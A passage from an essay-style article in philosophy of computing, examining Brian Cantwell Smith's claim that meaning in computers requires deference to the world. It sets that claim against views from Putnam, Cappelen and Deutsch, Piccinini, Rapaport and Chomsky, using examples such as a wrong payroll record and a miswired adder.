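# Whether meaning in computers requires deference to a world they do not control

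## What it means for a symbol to answer to the world

Computers work on symbols, which people take to be about things such as salaries, flights, numbers, and the weather. Philosophers disagree about what makes a symbol about something. The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1950–2025) argued that a symbol has meaning only if something beyond the symbol determines whether it is right or wrong. Smith called this relation deference. When a representation does not match the thing it represents, the representation is what needs correcting.

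A payroll database lists an employee's monthly salary as 5,000, but her contract gives her 4,000. The record is wrong, yet a technician who examined the storage device would find no fault. The bits are intact, the number has a permitted length, and the program that reads it calculates the correct tax on 5,000. A second firm may store the same bits for a worker who does earn 5,000, and that record is right. So the difference between the two records lies outside both machines, in what the two people earn. Paying the first employee 5,000 would not make her record correct, because the firm would have overpaid her.

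The record represents her salary as being a certain way, and because her salary is not that way, the record misrepresents it. Misrepresentation differs from damage, as when a failing disk scrambles the field, and from meaninglessness, as with a coffee stain on a payslip, which is about nobody's pay. The record in the example is undamaged and has a meaning, which is why it can be false. Calling it wrong presupposes a norm, a standard by which a state or an act counts as correct or incorrect. Here the norm is that the number in the field should equal the salary in the contract. Smith, in a late draft of *Computational Reflections*, calls such relations normative because their two sides are unequal in worth. The situation represented, in his phrase, "holds the cards", and people want records that are true of it and build machines to keep them.

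Two of Smith's technical terms explain why the technician looks in vain. Something is effective if it can make a causal difference to what a mechanism does. The voltages that store the 5,000 are effective, because changing them would change the payslip the program prints. The salary itself is a fact about an agreement between a woman and a firm, and no circuit can read it. It is distal, or beyond the system's immediate causal reach; what lies within that reach is proximal. Being distal has little to do with physical distance. Smith counts abstract numbers, past and future events and hypothetical situations as distal, along with the paths of satellites. On his account, the relation of reference is itself non-effective, and no physical barrier can block it. A program that simulates traffic in Bangalore would still simulate that traffic if the computer were inside a lead vault.

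The contract did cause the record, since a clerk read the contract and typed the record. But the clerk's typing error belongs to the same causal chain, so anyone who wants to explain the norm in terms of causes has to say which causes count.

A mismatch alone does not show which side is at fault. Suppose a manager grants the employee a raise and enters 5,000 as an order to pay. If the bank then transfers 4,000, the transfer must be corrected, not the figure. The direction of deference is determined by which of two related things must be corrected when they fail to match. Smith gives a purer case from arithmetic. If a machine adds three and five and prints the numeral for seven, the output is wrong, because the machine's bits represent numbers and must match them. But engineers also use numbers to describe bits. To mask the lowest three bits of a memory cell, which means to block or reveal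 just those three, an engineer needs the pattern 111, which is seven in binary. An engineer who recommends eight has described the pattern wrongly, so the number must be corrected to match the bits. Smith thinks the direction of deference is a useful but fallible guide to which thing represents which.

### Whose deference?

Whether meaning needs deference at all is a separate question from whose deference it needs. The first question is whether the figure 5,000 would still be about a salary if nothing outside the database could show it to be wrong. The second arises because it is an accountant in the payroll office who treats the contract as the authority, compares the record with it and corrects the record. The program does none of this, and would process 50,000 as smoothly as 5,000. One can therefore grant that the record answers to the salary and still doubt that the program does more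 than store the number. Smith complains that computer science leaves the matter to tacit understanding, so programmers and users have to know for themselves whether adding a sum to a financial record merely updates the record or means that a person has got a raise.

Philosophers have an older vocabulary for the second question, in which "intentionality" means aboutness. In their encyclopaedia entry *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) use a sentence to explain the usual division between derived and original intentionality. The ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon because people who have beliefs about him use the marks to communicate. Similarly, a blue line on a map stands for a river because cartographers and walkers treat it that way. The marks and the line have derived intentionality, which a thing has only because someone uses or interprets it. Original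 intentionality does not depend on an interpreter, and the standard candidate is a mental state, such as the walker's belief that there is a river ahead.

Dennett and Haugeland also describe an American soft-drink machine that accepts quarters. When it accepts a metal slug, we say it has made a mistake. Suppose the machine is then moved to Panama, whose quarter-balboa (at least in the mintings of 1966 to 1984) was made from the same stock as the American quarter and had the same weight and size. The machine still goes into the same physical state for the same objects, but now the quarter-balboa is the right coin and the American quarter counts as a slug. Only the intentions of the people who build, own and use the machine make one acceptance correct and another an error. The same is true of the payroll record. If the firm decided that the field should hold next year's salary, and the employee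 will earn 5,000 next year, the record would become correct without any bit changing.

Dennett and Haugeland find the idea that no artefact could ever have original intentionality persuasive, but say it "is not really an argument". They even think it promising to deny that human mental states have some special, underived aboutness. The dispute over original and derived intentionality therefore cannot be settled by definition.

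Deference, too, can come from a system's designers or from the system itself. When designers fix it, people choose what the system's states must match and repair the system when they don't. A system with deference of its own would treat the world as the authority and revise its states, or even its concepts, accordingly. Smith and his friend John Haugeland, the philosopher who co-wrote the entry, both argued for the substantive claim that a thing needs deference of its own before its states can be about anything in their own right.

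### Deference to other speakers

Philosophers of language use "deference" in a different sense that is easy to confuse with this one. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. His idea of an elm was the same as his idea of a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms. Putnam explained this by a division of linguistic labour. Everyone who cares about gold has to learn the word "gold", he wrote, but not everyone has to learn to recognise the metal, because they can rely on a special group of speakers who can. On the usual reading, speakers who lack this knowledge defer to botanists or jewellers, and this deference fixes what the word means when they use it.

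The example belongs to externalism, the view that meaning depends on things outside the speaker. Tyler Burge gave another well-known example in 1979. A patient believes he has arthritis in his thigh, which is impossible because arthritis is a disease of the joints. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history, in a community whose doctors use "arthritis" for a wider range of complaints. There the man's word means something different and his belief may be true, though nothing inside him has changed.

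Deference to speakers connects one user of a word with other users, while deference to the world connects a representation with what it represents. A new payroll clerk who is unsure what "gross salary" means will defer to the accountants. But once the meaning is settled, the accountants' opinion does not make the figure in an employee's record correct. They may all believe that the employee earns 5,000 and be mistaken.

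Cappelen and Deutsch argue in *Reference Without Deference* that externalism never needed deference to speakers. Part of their case is historical. Neither Putnam's paper nor Burge's uses the word, and Putnam's remark about relying on others concerns how one finds out whether a lump of metal is gold. They call this epistemic deference, which means believing what experts say about a topic, and they do not object to it. Semantic deference would be a wish to refer to whatever the experts refer to, and they deny that sharing a meaning requires this wish.

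They begin by asking who the experts are. A leading arthritis specialist may speak only Mandarin, and it is hard to see how that person could fix the meaning of an English word. A linguist may know everything about the word "arthritis" but no medicine. That leaves English-speaking doctors, but they too can misuse the word. If we include only doctors who use "arthritis" correctly, then their usage cannot be what makes usage correct.

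Cappelen and Deutsch give counterexamples modelled on Saul Kripke's, which showed that people can refer to someone even if they believe hardly anything true about that person. One speaker takes religious gurus to be the authorities on arthritis. Another thinks experts are part of a system of repression and refuses to defer to them. They argue that both speakers still talk about arthritis when they use the word. People also discuss tallness without trouble, although there are no experts on it.

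Kripke himself required only that whoever picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person who passed it on. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has no such intention. Cappelen and Deutsch reject this requirement as well. They invent Alfred, an anarchist who has read Kripke and trained himself never to form the intention. Alfred's neighbours have a baby called Alpha, and when he grumbles that Alpha makes a ruckus at night, he is surely talking about the baby. On their view, causal connections among speakers hold a shared language together, and they do not expect anyone to reduce those connections to a list of necessary and sufficient conditions.

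These cases are strong evidence against requiring each speaker to have a particular mental attitude. They are weaker evidence against the view that deference is found in conduct. Cappelen and Deutsch conjecture in reply that Alfred could refuse any behaviour one named as deferential and make up for it in some other way, but this is open to doubt. If Alfred would not accept from anyone, even the parents, that he had mixed up two babies, it would at some point become hard to tell him from the owner of the aardvark.

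Even if Cappelen and Deutsch are right throughout, they remove only a speaker's deference to other speakers from externalism. The guru's follower who claims to have arthritis in his thigh is still wrong because of what arthritis is, whatever he or his guru may think. The counterexamples depend on this, because the man's odd opinions can be mistakes about arthritis only if he is talking about arthritis. Cappelen and Deutsch do not address whether a word could mean anything if no fact bore on its correct use.

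One could extend their reasoning to the second question. If Alfred can refer to the baby without any deferential attitude, perhaps a machine's symbols can refer without the machine deferring to anything. But Alfred has causal links to the neighbours, and through them to the baby, so anyone defending the extension would have to show that the machine has links of the right sort.

### Smith and his books

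Smith came to the subject as a programmer. According to the University of Toronto's *In Memoriam* (2025), he wrote software at the National Research Council in Ottawa before earning a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. There he developed 3-LISP, a version of the programming language Lisp in which a program could represent its own operations and act on them. The designer of such a language has to say what a program's symbols stand for, as well as what the program does with them. Smith later worked at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center and held professorships at Indiana, Duke and Toronto. He died on 6 September 2025.

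Smith develops this idea in three MIT Press books. One of them, *On the Origin of Objects* (1996), examines what it takes for a system to find objects in the world at all. Smith calls this registration, which means taking the world to consist of particular objects, properties and relations. In a later summary, quoted in Mitchell's *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (2026), he describes objects as "the results of registrational practices, rather than being the pregiven structure of the world". This complicates the payroll case, because "employee" and "monthly salary" are already ways of dividing up working life, and they fit a freelancer on commission badly. A record may then go wrong because its categories are poor, even when every number in it is accurate.

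Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contrasts reckoning, the manipulation of representations by systems that do not understand what the representations are about, with judgment, which is thinking committed to the world. Smith includes deference in his definition of judgment. In one of his examples, quoted at length by Keer (2022) in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, a computer is told to copy a file to the USB stick in its drive, but a trickster swaps the stick just beforehand. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick. Although the stick is centimetres away, the computer cannot at that moment distinguish the intended stick from whatever is in the drive. Smith sets a high standard for judgment, and Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, finds his conception highly idealised. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer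 scientist and close friend of Smith's, told the University of Toronto that the two of them "completely disagreed on the nature of intelligence".

*Computational Reflections* came out in May 2026, eight months after Smith's death. It turns from intelligence to computing in general and argues that computer science has taken over words such as "reference" and "semantics" for events inside the machine, so that its theory leaves out the employee the record is about. The opening chapter of the late draft introduces deference through an argument about what it takes for a program to make a mistake.

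## Why a computing mistake cannot be found inside the machine alone

A program is supposed to print prime numbers, which are whole numbers above one that are divisible only by one and themselves. It prints 38. In base ten, the ordinary notation, 38 means thirty-eight, which is twice nineteen, so the program has made a mistake. In base eleven, the same digits mean three elevens plus eight, or forty-one, which is prime. Smith uses this case to argue that nobody could find the mistake by examining the digits, however closely.

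1. A program that is supposed to list primes in base ten makes a mistake if it prints 38.
2. The same marks would be correct in base eleven, so the marks alone do not make the output a mistake.
3. Whether the output is a mistake depends on which number the marks denote and on whether that number is prime.
4. Neither fact is effective. An abstract number cannot push on a circuit, and neither can the relation between a numeral and its number.
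5. The norm for the output therefore depends on facts that play no direct part in how the machine runs.
6. To say that a machine adds, lists primes or plans a route is already to describe it by what its symbols mean, and a device whose states meant nothing would not be computing.
7. So meaning is essential to computing, although it has no immediate effect on what a computer does.

Steps 1 to 5 are about mistakes, but step 6 is about computing itself, so it needs separate support. Someone could accept that 38 is wrong only because of what it denotes and still think that a machine can compute with marks that denote nothing.

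Smith's argument allows for any number of machines that catch errors. A second program, working on the marks alone, could reject every string of two or more digits that ends in 8, because in base ten such a string always denotes an even number greater than two. In base eleven, however, it would reject the numeral for forty-one, which is prime. The programmer would then have to change the program, since nobody can change which numbers are prime. Smith claims that the marks and the circuits do not by themselves make anything an error.

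### A standard that looks internal

Smith argues that sorting items into an order is a success only if somebody wanted that order. Suppose a machine has to arrange unary numerals, which write a number as a row of that many strokes, from shortest to longest. A mechanism can detect length, and anyone can see whether the rows are in order without knowing that they stand for numbers, so it seems that a sorting mistake could be found inside the machine alone. But if the user had wanted the longest first, a machine in exactly the same physical state would have failed.

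The reply is correct, but it changes what the standard depends on. The standard for the primes depends on what the marks denote, while the standard for the sorted strokes depends on what someone wants done with the marks, which might denote nothing. Smith adds that such a wish generally depends on more distant facts. A clerk may want the shortest row first because the strokes record debts and the smallest debt falls due first. But a child might want the rows in order because they look tidy that way, even though the strokes represent nothing, and a sorting mistake could disappoint the child too.

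### Reference without a signal

Step 4, the claim that denotation is not effective, is easier to accept for numbers than for cities and galaxies, but Smith applies it to all of them. The traffic program from the earlier example is still about Bangalore inside a lead vault, because its relation to the city, unlike a radio signal, doesn't have to pass through the wall. Smith says the same of a program that models proton decay or computes the first million digits of π, and he would say it of a computer on Alpha Centauri.

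The epilogue of Smith's draft gives a more extreme example. While he was writing a sentence about the Andromeda galaxy, which is more than two million light years away, the galaxy had the property of being the thing he was thinking about. No evidence of this could reach the galaxy for more than two million years, and his thinking about it would never, as such, have any effect there. Few of the properties that things have could turn on a switch, and Smith concludes that "almost nothing is effective".

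Cutting the signal does affect some programs. Suppose the computer in the vault displays current traffic conditions instead of simulating them. It shows a clear road when the door closes, and an hour later a lorry overturns there. The display is now wrong. It can be wrong about the road only if it still refers to the road, so in this case losing contact causes an error without changing what the display refers to.

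These examples do not rule out a causal account of reference. People can think about Andromeda because its light reached observers on Earth, who named it and passed the name on. The vault keeps out new signals but does not undo that history, so a philosopher who believes that reference depends on causal history can accept everything Smith says about the vault. The digits of π are harder for such a philosopher to explain, since no one has ever received a signal from π. In a postscript, Smith says that non-effective relations presumably consist of relational facts among a great many effective things, so he does not treat them as an extra ingredient of the universe. He also allows that the way people use a symbol may help to settle what it means. His argument requires only that no part of the machine, while it runs, can respond to the reference relation itself.

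### Which side has to give way

Whether the machine defers to a number or the number defers to the machine depends on how the number is used. In the earlier arithmetic example, the machine's output had to match eight when eight was the sum, but when eight was a label for a mask, the label had to match the pattern of bits.

Programmers often talk about numerals and numbers as if they were the same thing, without harm. They speak of adding two eight-bit numbers, although only numerals have bits and addition, strictly speaking, applies to numbers. The phrase makes sense because everyone takes for granted which numeral stands for which number.

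Smith finds the same pair of relations in ordinary talk about thoughts. Suppose Ana thinks the election is ten days away, when it is nine. Her thought is correct only if it matches the calendar, so she is mistaken. A psychologist who reports that Ana thinks it is nine days away is also mistaken, even though the election really is nine days away, because the report is correct only if it matches what Ana thinks. Smith says this is so evident with people that it is pedantic to spell it out. He thinks it is much harder to see with machines, and he illustrates this with a small machine that adds.

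The machine reads two binary numerals column by column from the right, and one of its internal states records that there is a digit to carry. Smith then draws the same machine with one step changed, so that it drops the carry. If the change affects columns where both digits are zero and there is a digit to carry, the machine writes 0 where it should write 1. Given one plus one, it writes 0 in the right-hand column, carries 1, and writes 0 in the next column, so the sum comes out as zero.

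Anyone who sees the second diagram will say it is wrong. Yet a machine built from it would follow it perfectly and compute some function of its inputs as reliably as the original does. People still blame the machine. If "adder" were merely a label for whatever the machine does, the sensible response would be to stop calling it an adder. They are judging the machine by the sums of the numbers its digits represent, and Smith thinks they don't notice that this standard comes from outside the diagram.

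### Ink on paper

Many computer scientists would object that questions of meaning are irrelevant to computing. Automata theory, the mathematical study of simple abstract machines, describes a computer as a set of states with rules for moving between them. Complexity theory measures how much time and memory a task requires. Neither theory requires an account of what the states mean. One can even follow an everyday program step by step without asking what its symbols stand for.

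Smith accepts most of this but denies that it is an account of computing. He compares it to describing a written page as a distribution of points of ink. That description could be completely accurate without mentioning letters, words or language, but it would not be a theory of writing. Similarly, one can describe every move of a theorem-proving program without mentioning what its formulas mean, but the description would not present the moves as inferences. For Smith, an uninterpreted automaton is a material for computing, as paper and characters are materials for a text. He adds that only a tiny share of the possible arrangements of ink are intelligible writing, and that the programs people write are a similarly tiny share of the possible arrangements of digital states.

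Smith held much the same view more than forty years earlier. In his 1982 conference paper *Linguistic and Computational Semantics*, he asked why a calculator is a computer and a car is not. He answered that people take the calculator's parts to stand for numbers and functions, and understand how it is organised in those terms. He already conceded that one can usually explain the machine's behaviour without this interpretation.

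The draft also applies the point to programs. If a computer's memory is divided into two parts, one called the program and the other the data, changing the data while the program stays fixed will generally change the machine's behaviour, and so may changing the program while the data stays fixed. Smith argues that nothing in the bits makes one part the program. Affecting what happens is not enough to make something an instruction, since the shape of a bullet affects how a window breaks but is not an instruction to the window. Calling one part the program means treating it as a set of instructions, which the machine can carry out properly or fail to carry out.

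The comparison with ink is more persuasive as an argument that a physical description is not enough than as an argument that the missing element must be meaning. A record of where each card lay at each moment in a game of patience would leave out the game, because it would leave out the rules, such as the rule that a red six may go on a black seven. A player can break that rule even though the cards refer to nothing. Smith chose writing, which people use to convey meaning, so he assumes that computing resembles writing in this respect, which many of his colleagues would not accept. He acknowledges that computer science has a large body of work, called formal language theory, that treats languages as strings of characters without regard to meaning, and that his own view of language is a minority one.

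### Computing with meaningless strings

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini rejects step 6. In *Computation without Representation* (2008), he describes the received view as the claim that a computational state's meaning helps determine which state it is. He holds that the state's function within a mechanism determines this and that meaning plays no part. In the paper's 2004 preprint, he defended his view by arguing that it matches how computability theorists and computer designers tell computational states apart.

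Piccinini gives his simplest example of computation without representation in a blog post, *Does Computation Require Representation?* (2015). One can program a computer to put meaningless strings of letters into alphabetical order. Given "qzx" and "bvv", it should print "bvv" first. Piccinini grants that most computations manipulate representations, but denies that they have to.

Piccinini's *Computing Mechanisms* (2007) gives a fuller account, starting from what he calls digits. A digit is a type of physical state that a machine handles uniformly, such as all the voltages close enough to some set value. A simple circuit called a NOT gate takes in a digit of one type and puts out a digit of the other. Engineers wire many gates together and synchronise them to make a circuit that takes in strings of digits and puts out other strings. Piccinini defines a computing mechanism as one whose function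 is to produce output strings from input strings, and possibly from its internal states, by a general rule. The rule must apply to all the strings, and its result must depend on which digits a string contains and in what order.

Smith warns that devices in which nothing represented anything would be as far from computing as random splashes of ink are from language. Piccinini's definition does not require representation, but it still excludes the weather, digestion and genuinely random number generators. The weather has no function. Digestion has a function, but it does not work on strings, since chewing and digestive fluids reduce food to much the same paste whatever order it was eaten in. A genuinely random generator produces strings of digits, but no rule specifies which digit comes next. Piccinini can also explain what a program is without calling it a set of meaningful instructions. He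 treats it as a part or state of a mechanism that makes another part perform different sequences of operations. Some automatic looms have such a part, and he thinks they execute programs without computing anything.

Piccinini's account also allows for mistakes. A mechanism miscomputes when the function it is computing assigns one output to an input and the mechanism produces another. He notes that a sorter can compute correctly or incorrectly whether or not it represents anything, just as a painting can represent its subject correctly or incorrectly without computing. He treats addition inside a circuit as an operation on strings of numerals. On this view, a table for Smith's miswired adder lists the digit to write for each pair of digits, with or without a carry. The machine departs from the table in one place, and one can describe that departure without mentioning a number.

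A mechanism can make a mistake in computing a function only if it "is computing" that function. A miswired adder conforms exactly to the table that describes its actual wiring, so it counts as a failed adder only if something makes the addition table the one it is supposed to follow. Piccinini appeals to the machine's function, in the sense of its purpose. In 2007 he stayed neutral about what gives a thing its function, but by 2015 he was explaining functions as causal contributions to the goals of organisms. On that account, an adder is supposed to follow the addition table because doing so serves the people who use it.

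So Piccinini also looks beyond the wiring to find the mistake. Smith cites him as an example of blanket mechanism, which would restrict the theory of computing to effective things and relations, but the label fits him only loosely. Both philosophers think describing the local causes leaves out the standard of correctness. They disagree about whether that standard has to involve anything the machine's states represent.

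Piccinini has a further reason for leaving representation out. If a process counts as computing only when some mind interprets it, and minds themselves work by computing, then every mind would need another mind to interpret it, without end. Dewhurst's *Rejecting the Received View*, which defends Piccinini against criticisms adapted from the philosopher Mark Sprevak, argues that representation makes computing relative to an observer, so anyone who wants an objective account of computation should not require representation.

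These objections count against Smith's 1982 work, which described meaning that people attribute to machines. They are weaker against the view that some meaning needs no interpreter, though anyone who holds that view must explain where the meaning comes from. Piccinini's own position also leaves some role for observers. When a reader of his blog post remarked that purpose is in the eye of the beholder, he conceded that some of it may be.

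Piccinini's account may also fail on its own terms. Maley, in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, agrees that an account of computing without representation would be useful, because representation is hard to explain. But he argues that Piccinini's account fails, and focuses on its requirement that computing mechanisms process medium-independent vehicles, which are roughly states that one can define without specifying what they are physically made of. If Maley is right, Piccinini has not yet said what computing is, but the program that alphabetises nonsense is still a problem for anyone who thinks that computing requires meaning.

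### Does computing need meaning, or do only some mistakes need it?

Smith describes another awkward case, a machine that reads a row of strokes and stops in one state if the number of strokes is even and in another if it is odd. He says the machine computes whether the number is odd or even, provided that finding this out is a goal of the machine or of its user, and he grants that the strokes need not stand for anything. He requires a goal because correlation is common. A tree's rings vary with its age and carry information about it, but we would not say that they compute the tree's age unless that were their function.

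This concession is hard to reconcile with the same draft's conclusion that an automaton without representation does not compute and only passes from one state to another. Smith could reply that a goal is itself about something, so wherever there is a goal there is meaning. But that meaning would belong to the user's wish, as it did with the child who liked tidy rows, and the strokes in the machine would still mean nothing. That is not enough for step 6, which says that a device whose states mean nothing is not computing.

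Smith has a better argument for step 6, based on notation. Textbooks often define computability for functions of numbers, but machines work only with numerals, so what a machine can do with numbers depends on how people write them. If people wrote every number as a list of its prime factors, with ninety-one as [7, 13], a machine could factor a number by copying its input, but addition would become laborious.

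Smith says that with no limits on notation, even the halting problem becomes trivial. The problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop, and no machine can solve it. But if the code number for a program and its input began with 1 when the program stops and 0 when it does not, a machine could give the right answer by reading the first digit. Theorists exclude such notations by requiring a "reasonable encoding", which restricts how marks represent numbers. Smith infers that the limits of computing concern how machines represent numbers, and that the theory tacitly relies on representation.

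A defender of Piccinini can restate the unsolvability of the halting problem without mentioning numbers. Some machines can run any program fed to them as a string. Given one such machine, no machine can correctly sort all strings into those that would keep it running for ever and those that would not. A trick notation with the answers built in would only move the difficulty, because whoever devised it would have to sort the strings in advance. The restated theorem is about marks and mechanisms, and it holds whatever the marks denote, if they denote anything. What they denote matters again when someone uses the theorem to draw a conclusion about numbers.

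Smith's argument therefore shows only that mistakes depend on meaning in tasks that people define by what the symbols stand for. Such tasks are the main reason people have computers. The argument does not establish that computing needs meaning, or even that every computing mistake depends on it, because a machine can put nonsense words in the wrong order.

Suppose the program printed 38 because the programmer had made a mistake in the test for divisibility, while every gate worked and the machine followed the program exactly. If the machine's function was to run the program as written, it did not miscompute in Piccinini's sense. If its function was to print the strings on a certain list, which does not include 38, it did miscompute. But 38 is left off the list because thirty-eight is not prime. If someone had included it by accident, the list would need correcting, and a person would have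 to check the arithmetic to discover the error.

In arithmetic, one can write a rule for strings whose results always match the numbers, but no such rule can keep the payroll record from the earlier example matched to the employee's contract. Even a table of correct outputs for every input would not reveal that the record is wrong, because the contract is not one of the inputs.

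## Theories on which meaning does not depend on deference to the world

A payroll record can be wrong because it conflicts with a contract that the program never receives. Some philosophers accept this but deny that the contract has anything to do with what the record means. If a symbol gets its meaning from other symbols, a speaker's mind or a community's customs, the contract may determine whether the record is accurate without contributing to its meaning.

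### Meaning as a place in a network

Conceptual role semantics is the view that an expression gets its meaning from its role in a whole system of expressions. The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport presents an unusually strict version in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics* (2002), in response to John Searle's Chinese Room argument. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows a rule book for handling Chinese characters to produce answers that pass for a native speaker's. Searle concluded that handling symbols by their form is not enough for understanding them. Rapaport thinks it is enough if there are many symbols with many connections among them.

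Rapaport begins with ordinary semantics, which pairs symbols with the things they stand for. A computer system can store a representation of a chess piece, but not the piece itself. The word and the representation are then both inside the system, and Rapaport counts the study of links between internal items as syntax. On his account, a player understands "bishop" because she connects the word with her own representation of a piece of wood of a certain shape, and the wood itself adds nothing more to her understanding.

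The representation of the wood now needs a meaning too. If we understand one set of symbols by means of a second, we must already understand the second, and bringing in a third only postpones the problem. Rapaport ends the regress with a system that we understand by getting used to working with it, as a student comes to understand a formal proof system by learning which moves it allows. He thinks this is how people understand the language they think in.

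Finally, Rapaport argues that a system can consult only its own representations, so no relation between those representations and outside objects can help it understand anything. He accepts that an outside observer may want to check whether the system's beliefs match the world, but he regards that as a different task from explaining how the system understands.

Rapaport illustrates this with Cassie, a computer model of a mind built as a network of nodes joined by labelled links. When Cassie hears that something is round, she makes a node for the thing and links it to her concept of roundness. When she learns that round things have curved surfaces, she adds another link, and "round" comes to mean more to her. If all she knew about trunks was that elephants have them, she would know very little about trunks, but each new fact would add to her understanding.

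Rapaport borrows an example from Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum about an enormous database of everyday knowledge. They claimed that if someone replaced all its terms with labels such as G001 and G002, we could work out what each label must mean from its connections. But they add that we would use our knowledge of the world as well as the connections. Rapaport grants that if a network is too simple, its pattern fits too many things.

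The philosopher David Lewis had already objected to theories of this kind in 1972. He imagined translating English into an invented language, "Markerese", and pointed out that someone could know a sentence's translation without knowing the conditions under which the sentence would be true. Rapaport replies that translation is all anyone can do. He argues that Cassie doesn't need truth conditions for "Lucy pets a dog" because belief conditions are enough. She should believe the sentence if and only if she believes that one individual is called Lucy, another is a dog, and the first pets the second. If a second agent, Oscar, calls her sentence true, he is only saying that he believes it too.

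Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised an objection to conceptual role semantics in general that also applies to this theory. If a word's meaning is its whole role in a person's beliefs, no two people ever mean quite the same thing by it, and even one person's meaning shifts from day to day. Rapaport readily accepts this. He says he has only a hazy idea of what "punt" means in American football, and that if he used it wrongly to a fan, a little more conversation would clear up the confusion. That seems right about conversation, but it leaves open what the two of them are converging on.

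### Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam's 1975 paper, which contains the elm and beech example, also contains a test for such theories. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H2O. The inhabitants call it "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the liquids apart, so a speaker on Earth and her double on Twin Earth could have had all the same thoughts and habits. Putnam held that the Earth speaker's word still referred to H2O and her double's to XYZ.

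Human doubles are a slightly awkward example here because human bodies are full of water. Two copies of Cassie avoid the problem. If there were one on each planet and their networks matched node for node, then by Rapaport's theory "water" would mean the same to both, because it would have the same role in both networks. Rapaport allows that an outside object may correspond to a node, but says it is irrelevant to explaining what the term means.

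This answer is right for some purposes. Both Cassies will draw the same conclusions from the same inputs, so anyone who wants to predict their next inference needs to know only the network. But suppose someone brings Earth water to Twin Earth by spaceship and pours the second Cassie a glass. She records that the glass contains water, and the first Cassie, on Earth, records the same of her own glass. If Putnam is right, the first record is true and the second is false, even though the networks and the liquids are the same. The word has the same role in both networks, so its role cannot explain the difference.

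Not everyone shares Putnam's judgement about "water". Perhaps in 1750 the word covered any liquid that looked and behaved like water. The example of the two firms' matching payroll records supports Putnam's point without relying on chemistry, because the figure 5,000 can have the same role in both databases even though only one of the records is right.

Some philosophers respond by dividing meaning into two factors, an internal role and an external reference. Rapaport says that only the internal role is needed to explain how someone understands a language. He largely follows Gilbert Harman's theory, but Harman counts relations to things in the world, including past and future things, as part of a concept's role, so on Harman's version the two Cassies' words can differ in role. Conceptual role semantics therefore does not have to exclude the world. Rapaport's version excludes it because he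 counts only what the system itself can consult.

Rapaport discusses an example from the philosopher Barry Loewer that shows how much this leaves out. Arabella looks out of a window and says in German that it is snowing, and her listener comes to believe it. Loewer argued that the listener must rely on knowing when the German sentence is true. Rapaport thinks the listener needs only a rule that one should generally believe what reliable people say. He prefers this to a rule that what reliable people say is true, because reliable people can be mistaken, and Arabella might be looking at fake snow on a film set.

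But Arabella is mistaken because it is not snowing. On Rapaport's account, someone who calls her mistaken is reporting their own belief about the weather. If the fake snow fooled everyone, nobody would believe that it wasn't snowing, but it still wouldn't be. Rapaport could agree, since he never denies that truth exists. He and Brian Cantwell Smith disagree about whether a theory of meaning has to explain how her sentence can be false.

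In 1985 Smith pointed out that formal semantics relates a language to a model of the world, which leaves a gap between the model and the world. He concluded that something was missing from the theory, but Rapaport takes the same observation to show that semantics never dealt with the world.

Smith later gave an example that works as a reply. A programmer accidentally gives Michigan State and Montana State the same label, MSU. Someone asks the program whether two students, one from each, attend the same university. The program compares the labels and returns "true". By the usual semantics of programming languages, that answer is correct because the labels are identical. Smith compares this semantics to wrapping the computer in mirrors that face inwards.

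Cassie could make the same mistake by having one node for both universities. Her belief conditions would be satisfied, so she ought to believe that the students attend the same university. Rapaport might reply that she would soon hear that MSU is in Michigan and in Montana, and would then split the node in two. He calls such adjustments negotiation, and allows that one can negotiate with the world as well as with other speakers. This is a reasonable account of how she would find the mistake if she heard both facts, but it doesn't explain why splitting the node would be a correction and not merely a change, because that explanation has to mention that there are two universities.

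### Chomsky and the city of London

Rapaport thinks words may well be related to outside things, but that these relations don't matter to understanding. Noam Chomsky goes further and denies that the scientific study of language has any use for such relations. In his view, its subject is a state of the speaker's mind, which links sounds with meanings and makes certain ways of thinking and talking available. He attributes reference to people using words rather than to the words themselves.

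Chomsky bases his case on how ordinary nouns behave. In *New Horizons in the Study of Language and Mind* (2000), he observes that a speaker can complain that London is unhappy, ugly and polluted, and can propose rebuilding it a hundred miles away, and listeners will easily understand. But "unhappy" describes the people, "ugly" the buildings and "polluted" the air, and the rebuilt city might keep none of them. No single object seems to have all the features the speaker attributes to London. Chomsky concludes that the unity of "London" comes from the speaker's way of thinking, so there is nothing in the world for a theory to pair with the word.

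Chomsky also responds to Putnam with an example. If someone dips a tea bag into a cup of tap water, the cup contains tea. But if the water company put tea into the reservoir as a purifier, Chomsky says, what came out of the tap would still be water, even if a chemist could not distinguish it from the tea in the cup. So chemical composition does not settle what people call "water", though Putnam's story might suggest that it does.

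Chomsky extends the argument to vision. In some experiments, a series of simple displays makes people see a rotating cube when there is no cube. We would ordinarily say that they misperceive. Chomsky thinks the theory of vision does not need this judgment, because it describes the same internal process whether the cause was a cube, a film of a cube or the experimenter's displays. If he is right, a science of internal representations does not need objects for them to represent, or a standard by which they could be wrong.

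Smith agrees with much of this. His views on registration allow a city to be a district for one purpose and a population for another. But even something without precise boundaries can make a statement about it false. A driver who says that London is north of Edinburgh is wrong whether he means the district, the buildings or the people.

The tea example even supports Smith's view. If Chomsky is right, whether a cup contains water or tea depends on how the liquid got that way, which is a fact about the cup and the reservoir. A guest who does not know this history may take a sip and sincerely say that the cup contains tea, but she will be mistaken because of what happened at the reservoir. Even if her mind supplies the concept of tea, her remark has to match a history that her mind does not supply.

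Smith objects that internal theories of meaning would make it impossible to think about home once home had disappeared over the horizon. Chomsky can answer that the traveller refers to her home even though the word "home" does not. If so, something like deference is still part of how people use words. Chomsky leaves it outside the science of language, and perhaps linguists can do without it. It is harder to leave out of a theory of payroll programs, because people keep payroll records mostly to check what employees really earn.

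### How a whole community can be wrong

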